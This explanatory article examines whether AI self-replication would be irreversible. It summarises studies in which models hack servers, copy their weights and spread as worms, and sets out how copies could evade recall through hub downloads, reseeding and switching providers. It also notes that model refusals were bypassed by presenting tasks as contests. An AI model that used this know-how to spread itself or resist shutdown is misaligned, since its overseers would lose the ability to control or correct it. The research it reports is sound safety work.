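# Is AI self-copying irreversible? The argument that spread copies cannot be recalled

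## The claim and the terms it uses

Self-copying, also called self-replication, happens when an AI system sets up another running copy of itself without human help. Researchers and AI companies have long listed it among the ways people could lose control of such systems. This worry often comes with a stronger claim, that once copies have spread across computers that nobody controls as a whole, nobody can recall them or shut them down. On this view, self-copying is a point of no return, and governments should forbid it before it first happens. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports a milder version from safety experts, that developers cannot easily track down or shut off copies running in places they do not know about. Much of the dispute is over whether recalling copies would be difficult or impossible.

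### What a copy consists of

An AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Training, a long computation that fits the model to enormous amounts of data, produces these numbers. Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model. The file is large but portable. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as about 119 gigabytes. Qwen is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access to the models.

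A weights file on a disk does nothing by itself. It needs compute (processors, memory and power) to run, and to do anything beyond producing text it also needs a harness, the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. With a harness, a model can rent a server rather than only describe how to rent one. A stored copy is a weights file on a disk, and a running copy is a model that is loaded on a machine, called its host, and acting through a harness. A host can also be a group of machines, as when researchers at Anthropic split one small model across 15 television boxes, none of which had enough memory to hold it alone.

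Air and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research use self-copying to mean moving the weights, the harness and the prompt (the written instructions that set the system its task) to a new machine and getting the model to respond there. Some agents could spread without copying all of this. The Alignment Forum post *personality self replicators* describes agents that consist of a few text files and an open-source framework, and that call a language model running elsewhere. Such an agent needs to copy only the text files. Whoever runs the model can cut the agent off, although the post's author still expects such agents to be about as hard to shut down as computer viruses. The argument about irreversibility is mainly about copies that carry their own weights, because no supplier can cut them off.

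Air and colleagues also distinguish capability, whether a system could copy itself if it tried, from propensity, whether it would try. A criminal might launch a self-copying system on purpose, or a system might start copying itself without being told to. The difference matters for deciding who a prohibition should apply to, but much less for recall, since a copy on a stranger's server is equally hard to find whether a person or the system itself put it there.

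### The argument step by step

Set out in full, the argument has four premises and two conclusions:

1. An AI system can make copies of itself cheaply.
2. The copies can run on machines under no common control.
3. The copies can multiply faster than anyone removes them.
4. No authority can stop them all.
5. Therefore nobody can undo the first successful spread.
6. Therefore governments and developers should prohibit self-copying in advance.

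The easiest of these to accept is that copying is cheap. Training a leading model costs many millions of dollars, while duplicating the finished file takes about as long as a large download. But running the copy costs money for as long as it continues, and somebody has to pay, knowingly or not. Air and colleagues put the rent for the two graphics processors that their larger Qwen model needs at $5 to $8 an hour.

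The premise about control is that no person or body can switch off all the machines, or even has a list of them. Each machine still has an owner who can switch it off.

The two best-known accounts differ on speed. Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and compared this with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion. The comparison somewhat overstates the copies' advantage, because the researchers gave their system a known, weakly defended target, whereas a system at large would first have to find one. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, expect a population running on household devices to grow slowly, with a doubling time of days. They still think it would be hard to shut down, since there is no central point from which to do it.

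If they are right, the argument doesn't depend much on how fast the copies spread. A recall that reaches 99 copies in 100 fails if the last one can make more, so a slow-growing population would survive if nobody could locate all of it. A fast-growing population inside one company's data centre might be eliminated within hours. The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that no authority can stop all the copies, and whether that premise is true depends on what "can" means.

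### Three meanings of "irreversible"

In the most literal sense, a spread is irreversible if no effort, however great, could undo it. This is almost certainly not true of the systems under discussion, because running copies need electricity and working hardware, and people supply both. People willing to switch off every computer and wipe every disk could end any population of copies. An AI system that could defend its own power stations and build its own chips might be an exception, but it would need abilities far beyond self-copying.

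A more plausible meaning is that people could remove the copies only by making sacrifices nobody would accept. No government would disconnect its country's banks and hospitals for a week to clear out a program that steals computing time. Irreversibility of this kind depends on how much harm the copies do. Copies that only waste electricity may persist for decades because removing them is not worth the trouble, but if they start killing people, governments will accept sacrifices that looked absurd before. This is a problem for the argument, which requires the spread to be both permanent and grave, because people will sacrifice more to end a graver harm.

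The remaining possibility is that removal works but comes too late. If a copy destroys a hospital's records, deleting the copy a few days later does not restore them. The harm is then irreversible even though the spread can be reversed, and the copies need not persist for long. Defenders of a prohibition can therefore answer the point about cost by saying that governments may well become willing to pay, but perhaps only after the damage that persuades them.

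"Shut down" can also mean two different things. Recall means stopping every running copy and preventing any from being restarted. Suppression means keeping the number of running copies low without eliminating them. Email providers have never eliminated spam, but they suppress it well enough that most people can use their inboxes. AI copies might likewise be suppressed but never recalled, and whether that would be tolerable depends on what a few surviving copies could do. Suppression may be nearly as good as recall if harm takes thousands of copies working together, but it offers little protection if one copy can cause a disaster.

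The steps of the argument depend on the meaning of "irreversible" in different ways. The premises that copying takes few resources and that the machines are scattered are claims about technology, and they work with any meaning of the word. The premise about speed supports the worry that a response would come too late, because copies that spread faster than they can be removed for even a few days may do their damage in that time. It does not show that the spread is permanent, since growth slows as suitable machines run out and defenders can get faster. "No authority can stop them all" is defensible only if it means that stopping them all would take more sacrifice than any authority would accept, and the same qualification applies to the conclusion that nobody can undo the spread. That conclusion is also about recalling the copies, so it would still hold if they were successfully suppressed.

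An argument for prohibiting self-copying can rest on cost or on lateness, but it also needs a premise about how bad the harm would be. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) make the usual case for prevention, which is that existential risks call for action beforehand because nobody gets to learn from the failure and humanity could never recover its full potential. A lingering population of copies that sends fraudulent email is not a risk of that kind, and people would have plenty of time to learn from it. Irreversibility alone does not normally justify a ban either. Companies routinely and lawfully publish model weights, which they cannot take back. Anyone who wants to forbid self-copying but allow open-weight releases has to point to a difference in expected harm.

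### Who makes the claim, and how strongly

Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, has made the claim most strongly. In May 2026 he told the *Guardian* that a time was coming soon when "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", since such a system could send out its own weights and set up copies on thousands of machines, as quoted by Landymore in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He did not qualify this forecast by saying how difficult a shutdown would be. In a paper that month, Ladish, Air and colleagues were more careful, warning of a growing population of agents that "no one owns and no one can easily shut down". The word "easily" makes this a claim about how hard it would be to shut the agents down.

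Zhou and Freeman belong to Anthropic's red team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models. In an October 2026 post, they call a self-copying system on household devices "challenging to shut down". In the post's most noticed line, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), they say people should make their systems harder to spread through but also "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay". They predict that recall will fail, but they still recommend hardening devices to suppress the copies, which would make little sense if they thought the copies were unstoppable.

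Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a different claim, though he is often grouped with these writers. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet with a "persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers under remote control. He had in mind an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He does not say that the botnet would be impossible to remove, and his fear is closer to the harm it could do before it is removed than to copies that last forever. He therefore proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating limits on the pace of progress.

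Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) leaves the question open. It notes that strong AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single machine to switch off, and that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. This is a weaker claim than Ladish's, but a cautious government might still act on it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have loosened their rules on self-copying. Anthropic's safety policy at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. Air and colleagues recount that the company downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026, while OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release. Several public declarations, by contrast, have named self-copying as a line that no AI system should cross.

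### The main replies

Critics have three main answers, which bear on different premises.

Security professionals' first reply is that hosting is finite. Copies need machines, and machines that can run a capable model are scarce and expensive. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, made this point against Amodei in Sabin (2026), *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. He said that an ordinary botnet hijacks devices at little running cost, while a swarm of AI agents needs models and compute, which gives defenders "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thinks it infeasible for now that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could replicate itself at all. Air and colleagues concede part of this, saying that the main bottleneck is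 likely to be finding reachable, exploitable servers with suitable processors. The reply is strong against the largest models but weaker against the small ones that worry Zhou and Freeman, which could run slowly on hardware that people already have at home and seldom check.

A takedown is when a provider, a court or a police force removes particular copies, accounts or networks. This reply addresses the premises about speed and authority. If the copies rely on a commercial model, Lee says, its provider can watch for them and cut them off. If they carry their own weights, they have to move a very large file each time they spread. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, told the *Guardian* that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network at every step would make so much noise that defenders would almost certainly notice. Air and colleagues agree that the traffic is visible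 in principle, but point out that large model transfers are now routine wherever people work with AI, so a defender would have to distinguish the copies from ordinary transfers. A takedown removes only the copies that somebody has found, so recalling them all would also require finding the rest.

Running copies can decay even if nobody is looking for them. Owners restart their machines, replace them, change passwords and install security updates, and rented accounts run out of money. A copy that cannot repair itself or move on will eventually stop. This counts against the claim that copies are "here to stay", at least for those that behave like ordinary malicious software. An AI agent might do some of its own upkeep, and Zhou and Freeman stress that, unlike older malware, it could work out unfamiliar devices for itself. Decay also affects stored copies much less. A weights file on a disconnected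 disk uses no power and needs no password, and someone could restart the whole population from it.

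## Stored weights and running agents

A stored copy of a model's weights can last for years without money, power or skilled upkeep, while a running copy needs all three. Yet the harms people fear from self-copying would come from running copies. Anyone who argues that self-copying is irreversible therefore has to explain why the permanence of stored weights would make running agents permanent too.

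### What happens to a file after release

Developers usually publish a model by uploading its weights to a hub, a website where anyone can download them. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, uploaded Kimi K3 to the best-known hub, Hugging Face. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Moonshot called it the first open model of that size, according to Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026). Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and counted seven providers already offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter. In November Moonshot also released the weights of a newer flagship, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

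Most weight files are smaller than K3's. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) gives about 1 terabyte for the top open models, and the Qwen model in Palisade's experiment takes up roughly an eighth of that. The smallest of Meta's Llama 3.2 models has 1 billion parameters, which take up 2 gigabytes in a common format that uses two bytes per parameter. Many films are larger. A file that small is easy to move and hide, but the model is also less able to do harm or keep itself running.

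People who download a model often upload it again. Hugging Face's *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2.6* records one user copying an entire earlier Moonshot model, including its licence, into a separate account. The model's description also links to ModelScope, another hub that carries Moonshot's models. Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.7 Code* lists a later model in another user's storage, split into 64 parts of up to 9.8 gigabytes each. Moonshot's licence lets anyone redistribute the files, so these copies are lawful. The models would still be available if Moonshot deleted its own pages.

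Users also shrink the files. Within weeks of K3's release, qtum's *Kimi-K3-GGUF* offered a version of about 540 gigabytes, roughly a third of the original size. It predicts text noticeably worse, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where 1 is perfect) of 1.96 against 1.35 for the full model, but qtum still considers it usable. A hub that searched only for exact matches of the original file would miss it. Files can be made much smaller if nobody needs to run them in compressed form. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports shrinking weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss, enough to cut the time a thief would need to send them out of a data centre from months to days.

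### The LLaMA leak

Meta tried to take back a model in 2023. On 24 February it announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights only to researchers whose applications it had approved. On 3 March someone posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked to the public. Meta did not deny the leak. CyberScoop reported that the link spread quickly and that several torrents soon offered the model.

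According to a detailed account by a developer who goes by shawwn, the torrent was slow but included the personal download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, which still worked. shawwn publicised the link, and Meta reacted quickly, shutting off the one source it controlled within two hours. Ninety minutes later shawwn, a lone volunteer, had replaced it by putting a full copy of the weights on a commercial storage service and pointing a download script there. The announcement drew more than 140,000 views, and shawwn assumed that thousands of people got the model this way.

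Meta then turned to copyright law. On 6 March it asked Hugging Face to remove copies that users had uploaded. The hub complied, and its chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned users against uploading the weights. In a notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to take down shawwn's script. Under the policy in GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process*, the site leaves forks (other users' copies of a project) alone unless the complaint explicitly includes them. Meta's agent had included them, stating that most forks also infringed, and GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. But the notice targeted a script for downloading the model, and the weights themselves were stored elsewhere.

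The requests probably kept some casual users from finding LLaMA, but it remained widely available. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that anyone in the world could get the model "without monitoring or oversight". They added that open models of this kind "will always be available to bad actors". Nobody, including the senators, has a count of the copies.

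By then Meta had little reason to keep trying. Soon after the leak, the company said it would not give up its open research practices (Fortune, 2023). In July 2023 it published Llama 2, whose weights anyone could download and use for many commercial purposes, and it kept publishing weights up to Llama 4 in April 2025. Once Meta was giving away better models, the leaked one hardly mattered. The episode is good evidence that a company cannot undo a leak with a few weeks of copyright notices, but weaker evidence about what governments could do with police powers and several years if a model frightened them.

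LLaMA was also just a file. It had no harness to run it as an agent, and shawwn compared using it to autocomplete. People ran it when they wanted to and closed it when they had finished, so although the leak was permanent, it didn't create a population of agents that someone would have had to track down.

In 2024, Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM 2 and withdrew it a few hours later because they had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the model, and they uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media concluded that nobody could effectively remove it from the internet. That is likely true, though a missed toxicity test is little reason to sue everyone who has a copy.

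Owners can sometimes find out who leaked a file. shawwn expected Meta to identify the leaker by matching the download link against its records, and Brown and colleagues recommend hidden watermarks in the weights for the same purpose. Identifying the leaker may deter future leaks, but it does not recall the copies that have already spread.

### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

Even if a developer destroyed a dangerous model on a government's orders, the government might have no way to confirm it. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, attributes this difficulty to how companies train models. They spread the work over many chips, keep many instances of the weights on those chips at once, and save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights at intervals during training. By the end of training, copies exist in many places, and a late checkpoint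 may be nearly as capable as the finished model.

Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Barnett argues that even tamper-proof logs of the whole process would not prove that no copy of the weights remains, because someone with access to the chips might still extract them by measuring physical side effects of the computation. The developer would find this much easier than an outsider, and may want to keep the model. Inspectors who arrive after training cannot rule out that someone copied the weights before they came.

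Barnett is writing about rival governments that each want to be certain the other has kept its word, and a small doubt may be enough to wreck their agreement. A recall can tolerate more doubt, because a checkpoint on a forgotten backup tape does no harm unless somebody who would run it gets hold of it. But the people in charge of a recall would have trouble finding out whether anyone like that still had a copy. A running copy draws power, sends traffic and may eventually do something that a person notices, while a file on a disconnected disk does nothing that searchers could detect. They would have to decide when to stop without evidence that they had finished.

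Barnett also rates developing a catastrophically dangerous model, even without releasing it, as almost impossible to reverse. If that is right, the point of no return comes during training, before any agent has copied itself, and a ban on self-copying would come too late to preserve the option of deletion. The rating looks too pessimistic for a model that one company has kept under close guard. Barnett similarly concedes that authorities might be able to stop weights from spreading further if a developer has shared them only with a limited group, but there is no such group once thousands of people have downloaded them.

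### Where an agent gets its weights

The agent in Palisade's experiment sent its whole weights file from each host to the next. No supplier can cut off an agent that carries its own weights, so people would have to find each host, switch it off or disconnect it, and then erase the file. If they only restarted the machine, it might load the model again. Large models are easier to contain because they take longer to send. Over a home connection of 100 megabits per second, Kimi K3 would take about 35 hours, while a 2-gigabyte model would take less than three minutes.

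An agent that uses an open-weight model can avoid these transfers by sending only its harness and instructions. The new host then downloads the weights from a public hub, and network staff would see an ordinary download from a reputable website. Agent software already fetches models this way for lawful users. The page for qtum's compressed K3 lists several programs that can do it, including OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for running agents.

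An agent of this sort gets its model from the hubs, and if they withdrew it, the agent could not easily set up new hosts. Its existing hosts would keep running because they already have the file, so people would have to shut those down as well to stop the agent altogether. To withdraw the model, Hugging Face would have to cut off every legitimate user and look for duplicates and compressed versions, and other hubs would have to do the same. Copyright, which was Meta's main tool against LLaMA, would be little use against a model whose licence allows redistribution.

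Personality self-replicators are agents that consist of text files and contain no weights. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes, roughly one thirty-millionth the size of Kimi K3, so an agent can move in about a second. It can run on a cheap server with no special processor, but the agent or its owner has to pay a provider for each use of the model.

The most promising way to stop a self-copying agent is to cut off its access to the model it runs on. If the agent relies on a private model such as Claude, a single company can close its account and try to recognise it when it opens another. If it relies on an open-weight model, it could move to a different seller, so competing companies in several countries might all have to refuse the same customer. K3 had seven sellers on the day its weights came out. Hosting companies could also close the agent's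 servers, if they noticed it among their many other small customers. Banks could block its payments, though cryptocurrency payments would be harder to block. These agents can also rewrite their own files, which makes them harder to stop. Copies would come to differ from one another, and those that happened to get past the filters would make the most further copies.

If every provider refused to serve a text-file agent, an agent with enough money could rent a machine with suitable processors and run an open-weight model there. Only the host could then cut it off. Early in 2026, few models outside the leading laboratories could keep an agent working for long, but by April Moonshot was advertising Kimi K2.6 on Hugging Face for background agents that run around the clock. Refusal by providers may therefore only delay an agent, and the length of the delay depends on whether it can afford its own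 hardware.

### Reseeding

Even if police and hosting companies stopped every running copy of an agent at once, someone could load a single surviving weights file on a new machine, connect it to a harness and start the agent again. Restarting a population from a stored copy in this way is called reseeding. Reseeding can reverse the extinction of a running population, but how much that matters depends on how often it happens and how fast defenders respond.

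A stored copy of an agent cannot start itself, so after a takedown a person or a running program would have to start it. A criminal who had been making money from the agent would have a motive, and a hobbyist might do it out of curiosity. It could also happen by accident, if a computer that was off during the takedown loaded its copy when the owner turned it back on. An agent that expected a takedown might leave copies where another program would start them later. If nobody wants the agent back and it has made no such preparations, the surviving files may never be run.

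What can be revived depends on which files survive. Kimi K3 as Moonshot published it is an ordinary model that people use for work. To revive a particular agent built on it, someone would also need that agent's harness, instructions and notes, or would have to write new ones. If the agent had trained its weights further, the altered file would exist only where the agent had put it. Defenders might then eliminate that agent by erasing every altered copy, even if the published model stayed on the hubs. A personality self-replicator, by contrast, can be preserved by keeping only its text files, which could fit in a single email, and any sufficiently capable model could revive it.

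Self-copying does not make the weights of an open-weight model any more permanent than publication already made them, but it does add agents that act without anybody in charge of them. With a private model, the first copy to leave the developer's servers creates a new problem, a file outside anyone's control, but a human thief could create the same problem. People who want to keep recall possible for private models should worry at least as much about theft as about self-copying.

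The other way to recall a model whose files survive is to control every machine that could run it. Barnett thinks this would be far harder than controlling training. Developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train a leading model, but a few are enough to run it. Some researchers have proposed finding a way to publish weights that developers can later disable. Without one, recalling a model requires erasing its files or controlling the machines that could run it.

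| Copy | Example | What recall would require | What authorities could realistically expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored, public | Kimi K3 on hubs and private disks | Erasing the file, its duplicates and its compressed versions everywhere, or controlling every machine able to run them | Making the model harder to find |
| Stored, private | An unreleased model on its developer's servers | Erasing the final weights, backups and checkpoints, along with any stolen copies | Probable deletion that nobody can prove |
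| Running, public weights | An agent using Qwen on hijacked servers | Stopping every host, then keeping anyone from reseeding the agent with weights from a hub | Suppression, or recall of one particular agent if its harness and notes are gone too |
| Running, private weights | A stolen model on rented servers | Stopping every host and erasing the weights there and wherever the agent or the thief sent them | Recall if defenders act before the file spreads, and suppression afterwards |

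## What experiments show about AI systems copying themselves

Researchers have shown that AI systems can set up running copies of themselves without human help, even on machines they have to break into first. In the main experiments, the researchers controlled every machine, and nobody tried to remove the copies while they spread. The results are good evidence that AI systems can copy themselves onto vulnerable machines, but they provide very little evidence about whether people could remove the copies.

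Self-copying has six stages: reaching a machine, gaining use of it, moving or downloading the weights, starting the model, confirming that it responds, and getting the new copy to repeat the process. An AI system can gain use of a machine by breaking in or by renting one. Renting takes money and may involve identity checks. The early experiments left out the break-in and concentrated on the later stages.

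### Copying when access is provided

In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, introduced RepliBench, a set of tests for the abilities that self-copying requires. It covers four areas: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of the developer's control, installing a model on new compute, and staying there for a long time. They tested five leading models on its 86 tasks, which are grouped into 20 families. They concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many of the components and were improving rapidly. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families.

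Scores rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to AISI's December 2025 trends report, as cited by Air and colleagues. But RepliBench scores each task separately, so a figure like this does not measure the chance of producing a complete copy. A system with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would pass all four only about 13% of the time.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole sequence at once and reported in December 2024 that two open-weight models could copy themselves. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in 90%. A forum post from the following weeks, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, answered "yes and no" to whether this was worrying, noting that the systems had only made running copies on a separate file system and that the statistics had gaps.

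A larger Fudan study from March 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested 32 systems ten times each. Each system ran in a container, a walled-off part of a server, and had to copy itself into a new container on the same server. The researchers told it to replicate and gave it the login details it needed. They also left some necessary software off the installation list, so the system had to work out what was missing. They counted a trial as a success if the copied model and its harness were both running at the end and the copy answered a greeting.

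Eleven of the 32 systems copied themselves at least once. The best succeeded in seven of ten trials, and Qwen2.5-14B, which is small enough to run on a decent home computer, succeeded in three. With only ten trials, seven successes are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

These results seemed to contradict those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested their own, generally stronger models and found that they could complete only a few of the important sub-tasks. Pan and colleagues think the companies failed to draw out their models' full abilities, and complain that they published too little about their harnesses for anyone to check. That may be right, but the Fudan task was also easier in one respect. OpenAI's test of acquiring resources involved a Bitcoin wallet and DeepMind's involved an account with a commercial cloud provider, while the Fudan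 systems received a passkey to a simplified login service on the local network.

Much stronger models have come out since, and there is now little doubt that an AI system can install a model on a machine somebody has given it. The more recent experiments test whether it can also obtain a machine on its own.

### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested hacking and copying together. They gave each AI system the address of a server with one easily exploited flaw and told it to break in, install a model and a harness, and start them. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

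In the best-known result, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of the 36 runs in which it agreed to try (81%), or 72% of all runs if its four refusals are included. It was installing the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B because the researchers had no access to Opus 4.6's own, so strictly speaking this was one model copying another. Air and colleagues treat the 81% figure as an estimate of what open-weight models will manage once they catch up with the leading private ones.

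The results for the Qwen models are more direct evidence of self-copying. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single data-centre processor, copied its own weights in 16 of 48 runs (33%), not counting 11 refusals. The much larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs and succeeded in 19% of the rest. Such refusals give little protection, because people who have the weights can train a model not to refuse. Even without retraining, the researchers sometimes got around a refusal by presenting the task as a security contest or a safety test.

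Claude Opus 4 was released in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 nine months later. Nearly all of the improvement in self-copying between them was in moving a very large file to another machine and getting the model to run there. The break-in was too easy to distinguish the models, since Opus 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 took full control of the target in 108 of their 109 combined runs. But Opus 4 ended up with a working copy in only 2 of its 36 attempts, and Opus 4.5 in 6 of 37.

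A copy matters much more if it can make further copies. Air and colleagues tested this by using each successful copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to attack another server. Excluding refusals, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the next and 6% for the one after that. The servers had different flaws, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean the copies were getting worse. If each copy had only one attempt, a chain would complete all three steps about once in a thousand tries. But an escaped system could try again, and a few failures would not matter if nobody noticed them.

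Qwen3.6-27B completed such a chain across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave the system on the first machine one instruction and did not intervene again. The chain produced three further copies, each running on its own weights, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. This single demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed.

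### Spreading through a network

A month later, researchers from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow tested whether copies could spread through a whole network (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). They built a prototype worm, which is malicious software that spreads between computers by itself, around an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one graphics processor. Older worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop them by fixing the flaws those attacks depend on. The prototype worked out a separate approach to each machine.

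In each of 15 runs, the researchers released the prototype into an isolated imitation of a company network with 33 virtual machines and left it alone for seven days. On average, it took over 23.1 machines and started copies of itself on 20.4. The longest lines of descent reached seven generations. Because the prototype could alter its own code, the researchers did not trust its logs and confirmed the copies by inspecting the machines directly.

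Only 44% of the worm's attempts to take over a machine succeeded, but it still spread because different copies kept returning to the difficult machines until one got in. The number of copies grew at a roughly steady rate at first, then levelled off as the easy machines ran out. The worm took about five days to reach half the network because the model had to answer hundreds of queries for each target. WannaCry, a conventional worm, hit hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017. Guan and colleagues say the slower pace gives defenders more time to respond, though they expect this advantage to shrink as models get faster.

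Most of these copies did not have the model's weights. Only 5 of the 33 machines were designated as having a graphics processor, and copies on the others sent their queries to a model running on another machine. To run several networks at once, the researchers served all queries in the main trials from a shared pool of graphics processors. They tested whether the model itself could be copied separately, on machines with graphics processors attached, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts. The seven-day trials are therefore better evidence about how a harness spreads than about how weights spread.

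The prototype also took over machines with flaws that became public only after its model had finished training. When given the published descriptions of the flaws, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three such machines. An organisation that takes weeks to install a security update would be exposed to a system like this in the meantime.

Palisade's systems usually had more trouble installing a copy than breaking in. The Toronto prototype found breaking in harder, and once it had taken over a machine, it started a copy there 88% of the time. The results probably differ mainly because the two teams made different stages easy. Palisade gave its systems a target that was easy to break into and let them work out the installation. Guan and colleagues found that their model kept making mistakes during installation, so they wrote special tools to help it. These figures don't show which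 stage would hold back a system outside the laboratory, where it might have neither advantage.

### Cheaper hardware

A system that needs data-centre processors can spread only to machines that have them. In their October 2026 study, Zhou and Freeman asked whether much weaker devices would be enough. They describe several experiments that are easy to confuse with one another.

One experiment used real hardware, with a model split across 15 off-brand Android television boxes that cost $55 each. The model, Gemma4-26B-A4B, has 26 billion parameters. According to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, the boxes together produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of words) per second. At that speed, an agent would need about seven hours to write 10,000 tokens, a modest amount for a task with many steps. People set up the boxes by hand, so the experiment showed that such devices can run a capable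 model but did not test whether an AI system could install one there.

The researchers built an isolated network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, placed the initial worm on one of them, and left the rest to GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model. The worm reached all eight machines in four of five trials, and seven in the other. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that Anthropic had removed some security steps. GLM-5.2 also installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, rather than itself. A self-contained population would need a single model capable enough to do what GLM-5.2 did and small enough to run on the devices.

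Zhou and Freeman think such a model is close. Models with up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the individual steps, but they make mistakes when doing them in sequence. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they should match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026. The forecast is plausible given how fast small models have improved, but it is about performance in the simplified tests. A model that passes them might still fail on real devices or run too slowly there to be useful. Even if it overcame both problems, Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to take days to double.

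Unfamiliar hardware may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Zhou and Freeman asked Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion parameters, to get Llama 3.1 8B running on nine kinds of machine, including a Mac and a small hobbyist computer, and it succeeded on eight. This kind of job often takes a human programmer hours of reading error messages.

The system also improved without further training. When one agent got stuck, the researchers started another and gave it the previous agent's notes on what had gone wrong. 华尔街见闻 reports that the first generation succeeded in setting up a model 45% of the time, and that later generations, which inherited the notes, succeeded 61% to 84% of the time. Letting the small model ask Claude Opus 4.8 for advice did not help, because it failed to ask useful questions. If copies at large could pass on notes, defenders could not assume that a device that had stopped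 one copy would stop the next. But the notes would have to reach later copies, and in the experiment the researchers' harness delivered them.

### How much help the systems had

In each of these experiments, the researchers did part of the work or made the task easier. The table shows which stages the AI systems completed in each study and what the researchers contributed.

| Stage | Pan and colleagues | Air and colleagues | Guan and colleagues | Zhou and Freeman, simulated devices |
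|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a machine | Researchers gave the address | Researchers gave the address | System searched a network of 33 machines | System searched a network of eight machines |
| Gain the use of it | Researchers supplied a passkey | System exploited one easy flaw | System exploited flaws planted on every machine | System got in, with some security steps removed |
| Move or download weights | System moved its own | Qwen moved its own, Claude and GPT moved Qwen's | System did so in a separate test | System moved a smaller model's |
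| Start the model and confirm that it works | System did both | System did both | System did both, using special tools | System did both |
| Repeat | Trial ended after one copy | Up to three copies in a row | Up to seven generations | Up to all eight machines |

Critics have focused on the targets. Jamieson O'Reilly, the offensive security specialist who doubted that large transfers would go unnoticed, also objected that Palisade's targets were poorly defended and that there was little monitoring, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Air and colleagues largely agree. Their servers had no web application firewall, no limit on repeated requests and no intrusion detection, and they left login details where real applications rarely keep them. Guan and colleagues tested what they call a worst case, with no antivirus or other security software and all the machines on one open network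 where each could reach every other.

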